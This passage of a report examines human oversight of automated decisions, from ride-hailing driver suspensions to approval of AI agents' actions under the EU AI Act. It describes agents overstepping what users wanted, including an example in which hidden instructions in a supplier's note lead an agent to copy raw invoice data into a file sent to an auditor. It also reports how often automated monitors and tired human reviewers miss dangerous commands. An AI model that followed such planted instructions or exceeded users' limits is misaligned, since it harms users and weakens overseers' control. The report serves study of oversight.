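An overseer may still find it hard to prove retaliation, because a manager can give her dull assignments or let her temporary contract expire without mentioning her overrides. The directive makes this easier for platform workers. If a worker shows facts that suggest she was dismissed for using her rights, the platform must generally prove that it had another reason. The article containing this rule doesn't mention overseers, so they depend on national law for similar help. Legal protection also doesn't stop employees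 from putting the company's interests first of their own accord, as some of the bankers and HR staff in the Joint Research Centre's interviews did.

Workers also have reasons to keep quiet. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Drivers with this fear are unlikely to complain about the rating system. The directive forbids platforms to punish people for complaining and requires them to provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives. The channel could also help workers find faults in the software. A driver flagged for detours can't tell whether the software made a mistake only about her, but if thirty drivers compare their cases, they may discover that it flagged all of them near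 the same closed bridge.

No study described here measured whether protecting overseers helps them detect more errors. The argument that it does is based on incentives and on cases such as Australia's Robodebt scheme. A platform could test this by giving overseers the same planted errors before and after it stopped recording overrides in their appraisals.

### Whether workers have uncovered faults

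In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

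Uber is appealing. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company told Reuters suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the practice.

The drivers' complaint alerted the regulators to the problem, and a Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, helped the drivers seek data on how Uber's software had treated them. The case is good evidence that workers can expose a fault from outside a company, but weaker evidence that they find faults other people would miss, since an auditor with access to Uber's procedures could also have noticed that nobody was reviewing the decisions. The process was also slow, taking six years from the complaint to the fine.

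Evaluations under the directive are meant to find such faults earlier, but they have had little time to produce results. Most countries haven't passed the necessary laws, and platforms only need to carry out an evaluation every two years. To learn what workers' representatives add, a platform could first have its own auditors examine a set of decisions. It could then give the same records to the representatives and their expert, and count the confirmed faults that only they found.

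### Cost, trade secrets and speed

Companies can object that human review is expensive. Parekh and Bell warn in *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article from the employment law firm Littler, that the stricter rules on automated systems may be challenging in some countries. For permanent removals, though, the cost may be modest. Uber called the fine disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If each case took two hours, including a conversation with the driver, one person could review them all in about seven weeks.

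Fraud cases are probably more numerous. Ropes & Gray mention reports that the ADCU, a British drivers' union, had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers said a company had wrongly accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Mistakes also cost drivers money. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from one American state, but if the European rate were a fifth as high, a short conversation before each permanent removal would be worth paying for.

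In its defence in Amsterdam, Uber argued that disclosing details of its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets, helping drivers to evade the checks and competitors to copy them. The court replied that the GDPR's exception limits the right to a copy of one's data, but not the right to know about automated decision-making. It added that Uber hadn't argued that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. According to Eurofound, an EU agency, a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply with the ruling.

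Evasion is still a reasonable concern. If drivers learn that three cancellations in an hour trigger an alert, a dishonest driver will stop at two. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, which arguably doesn't include every exact threshold. A platform could tell a driver which trips looked suspicious and why, and show the thresholds in confidence to the representatives' expert. In a lawsuit, courts must be able to order disclosure of confidential evidence and to protect it.

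Speed is the hardest of the three. If someone steals a driver's account and starts picking up passengers, the platform may need to block it within minutes, and Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies. The platform therefore needs a person on duty at all hours, but someone with two minutes to decide may do little more than confirm the alert. One solution is for that person to suspend the account immediately and for a colleague to hear the driver's side within a day or two, before any permanent decision. An innocent driver would still lose some income in the meantime. A company that defends quick suspensions because they are brief should publish how long they last and how many it reverses.

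## Human approval of what AI agents do

An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's files. Someone overseeing an agent often has much less time for each decision than a ride-hailing company's employee, who may have two minutes to judge a suspicious account. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person must approve each one, that person has 18 seconds per action and no time for other work.

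Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people decide with different amounts of information. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. The sensitivity figures below follow from the approval rates:

| What reviewers saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
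|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16 seconds | 55% | 8% | 1.26 |
| The exact action | 23 seconds | 43% | 10% | 1.45 |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 39 seconds | 33% | 13% | 1.60 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33 seconds | 24% | 14% | 1.77 |

Reviewers with more information refused more requests, both safe and unsafe, but they were also better at telling the two apart. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. At 33 to 39 seconds each, 200 requests would take about two hours to review, so one person couldn't keep up with one agent. The reviewer would still approve at least about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

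One of the study's examples shows why a short description isn't enough. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this step has no reason to refuse.

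### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. This is a form of automation bias, because a request for approval works like advice to go ahead, and a tired reviewer can follow it without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If so, reminding people that agents make mistakes may not help much.

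Users of Claude Code, an agent for writing software, approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the Spanish police and VioGén, the rate alone doesn't show that people are making mistakes, since most requests are probably harmless.

An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

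The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer who could lose her files. Testers who approved quickly may also have got through more requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, and it has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage logs from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, which in Baum and Laux's terms is a shift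 from acting as gates to acting as switches.

That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption isn't always oversight. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that people most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

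Clearer approval requests would help with some failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user asked to approve running "setup.py", for example, can't tell from the request what the program will do.

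### Asking a person less often

If most actions never reach a person, she has time to think about the rest. Figures from two companies give a rough idea of how much time:

| Actions that reach a person | Requests per 200 actions | Time for each, at 200 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 18 seconds |
| Those outside a restricted area of the computer (7.2%) | 14 | 4 minutes |
| Those that appear irreversible (0.8%) | 1.6 | Over half an hour |
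| Those on which an automated reviewer stops the agent (0.03%) | 0.06 | One request every 17 hours |

The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's analysis of almost a million actions by its customers' agents. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see everything that happened in its customers' systems. The other two percentages come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), which gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's own coding agents. Of these, 720 would have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

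**Approving plans** lets a person judge the whole task before it starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, so they seem to read plans more carefully, although some rejections are probably about style rather than danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a coding agent with one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. A plan can't cover everything the agent encounters while carrying it out. The plan for the invoices would have looked fine, because the hidden instructions came later.

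**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** focuses the reviewer's attention where a mistake would do the most harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. This sorting can go wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 software tools by their consequences. In a simulated ban on each kind of action, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. If the sorting were correct, a person would be asked to approve the email to the auditor, but that person would still need to see where the file's contents came from.

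**Sampling afterwards** takes little time but often misses the links between actions. The agent takes 1,600 actions in an eight-hour day, so a reviewer who checks a random 5% reads 80. If a harm consists of three actions, she has a 14% chance of seeing at least one and about a one in 8,000 chance of seeing all three. Sampling whole tasks would be better, but either kind of sampling happens too late to prevent the harm.

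**Automated monitors** check every action and call a person when necessary. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. Both companies warn that their monitors don't eliminate the risk, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

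A tired reviewer would add little to such a monitor. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if the errors had been unrelated, so people and the monitor apparently tended to miss some of the same commands. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. A reviewer who rarely gets requests from the monitor has more time, but after 17 hours without one she may have to work out what the agent has been doing before she can judge the next request.

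### Setting the limits in advance

Someone also has to decide what a monitor should stop. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that this decision should be a central part of overseeing agents. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and declines meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week the agent mostly turns down students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she can't see it in any single refusal.

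Under anticipatory oversight, she writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which in her case might include:

- **Purposes:** answer routine email, and put students' requests for supervision ahead of journalists' questions.
- **Boundaries:** decline meetings if necessary, but never forward an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations:** in unclear cases, give weight to her duty to mentor students.
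- **Escalation triggers:** return the decision to her before refusing the same student twice.

Technical controls have to make the agent follow the agenda. The person who wrote the agenda then inspects the record of what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process. Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop only if she can keep revising the limits in response to the system's behaviour, because setting them once would just be design. Baum and colleagues also hold that she owes an explanation to a student the agent harms, even if she wrote the agenda carefully and doesn't deserve blame.

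Their account is philosophical, and they acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could become theatre. Yan's experiment is the nearest thing to a test, and its results are discouraging. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task:

| How people gave permission | Excessive actions blocked |
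|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 60% |
| Decided only on actions that an automated check referred to them | 54% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 40% |

The rules could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" 81% of the time, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The experiment doesn't show why, but perhaps setting rules made people feel protected.

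The comparison has weaknesses. Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group that set rules, and the difference between that group and the automated check was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also set one crude rule for each kind of action and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't test the full cycle that Baum and colleagues propose. It does show that rules people write in advance can still leave much undecided.

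### Whether agents can meet Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply only to agents that count as high-risk. An email assistant usually won't count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants will. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid this classification just by adding a disclaimer if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

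Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. A readable record of the agent's actions would let an overseer monitor it and notice unexpected results. An agenda written as reasons would help her interpret what the agent did. Escalation triggers and the power to revise the agenda would help her override or stop the agent. Article 14 also requires measures that suit the system's autonomy and context, which need not mean watching every step. The draft European standard already has a heading for cases where real-time intervention is infeasible.

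Gardhouse and colleagues think the article rests on assumptions that often fail for agents. An overseer must be able to understand an agent's behaviour as it happens, but agents can act faster than people can follow, and they sometimes act in groups. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Providers may also know too little about the underlying AI model to make its behaviour understandable.

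Baum and colleagues suggest that Article 26, which requires deployers to take measures to follow the provider's instructions, could cover writing the agenda. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty clearly extends to complex oversight. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its instructions who must write the agenda, how often that person must inspect the record, and which actions need their approval.

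The objection about irreversible actions is the most serious, but it applies mainly to agents that can take such actions without waiting for human review. A reviewer can still override a hiring agent that can't send rejections until she has reviewed them, but if the agent sends thousands by itself, she can only correct the next batch. An agenda doesn't change that unless it includes a point where the agent must wait.

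The two positions also differ less in practice than in theory. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet their conditions, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do. They leave open whether going ahead would breach Article 14, since that depends on the case. They also assume one human principal in their analysis of responsibility, whereas the deployer of a hiring agent is usually a company.

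### Where affected people could take part

Even a diverse panel cannot read 200 actions an hour. One proposal is for affected people to help set the limits, choose which actions need consent, and review incidents instead. Baum and colleagues recommend input from affected people when the principal inspects the agent's record, but none of the studies described here tested whether a diverse group does any of these tasks better than a uniform one.

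Students could contribute to the research leader's agenda before the agent starts. They know that requests for supervision often come late because a problem has just arisen, which the leader might not think to write down. They could also say which actions need consent. An agent might treat a message about a student's absence as routine, but the student would want to approve any mention of her illness. Views on such limits differ even among people with no particular stake. In Yan's experiment, 23 of the 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for access to private information, ten chose "never" and two chose "allow".

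When something goes wrong, a review panel would need the record of the whole task. Each student sees only her own refusals, but several students could compare theirs, as the drivers near the closed bridge could. Baum and colleagues note that affected people also need recognised standing to object and the resources to do so. The research leader could give students a right to a written answer and pay them for time spent on reviews. She would also have to protect other people's confidential messages, perhaps by having an independent reviewer read them and report the pattern.

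Researchers could test the proposal by giving diverse and uniform groups of equal size the same description of an agent and asking each group to write limits for the agent. They could then run the agent under each set of limits, on the same tasks with planted harms, and count how many harms the limits stopped and how many legitimate actions they blocked.
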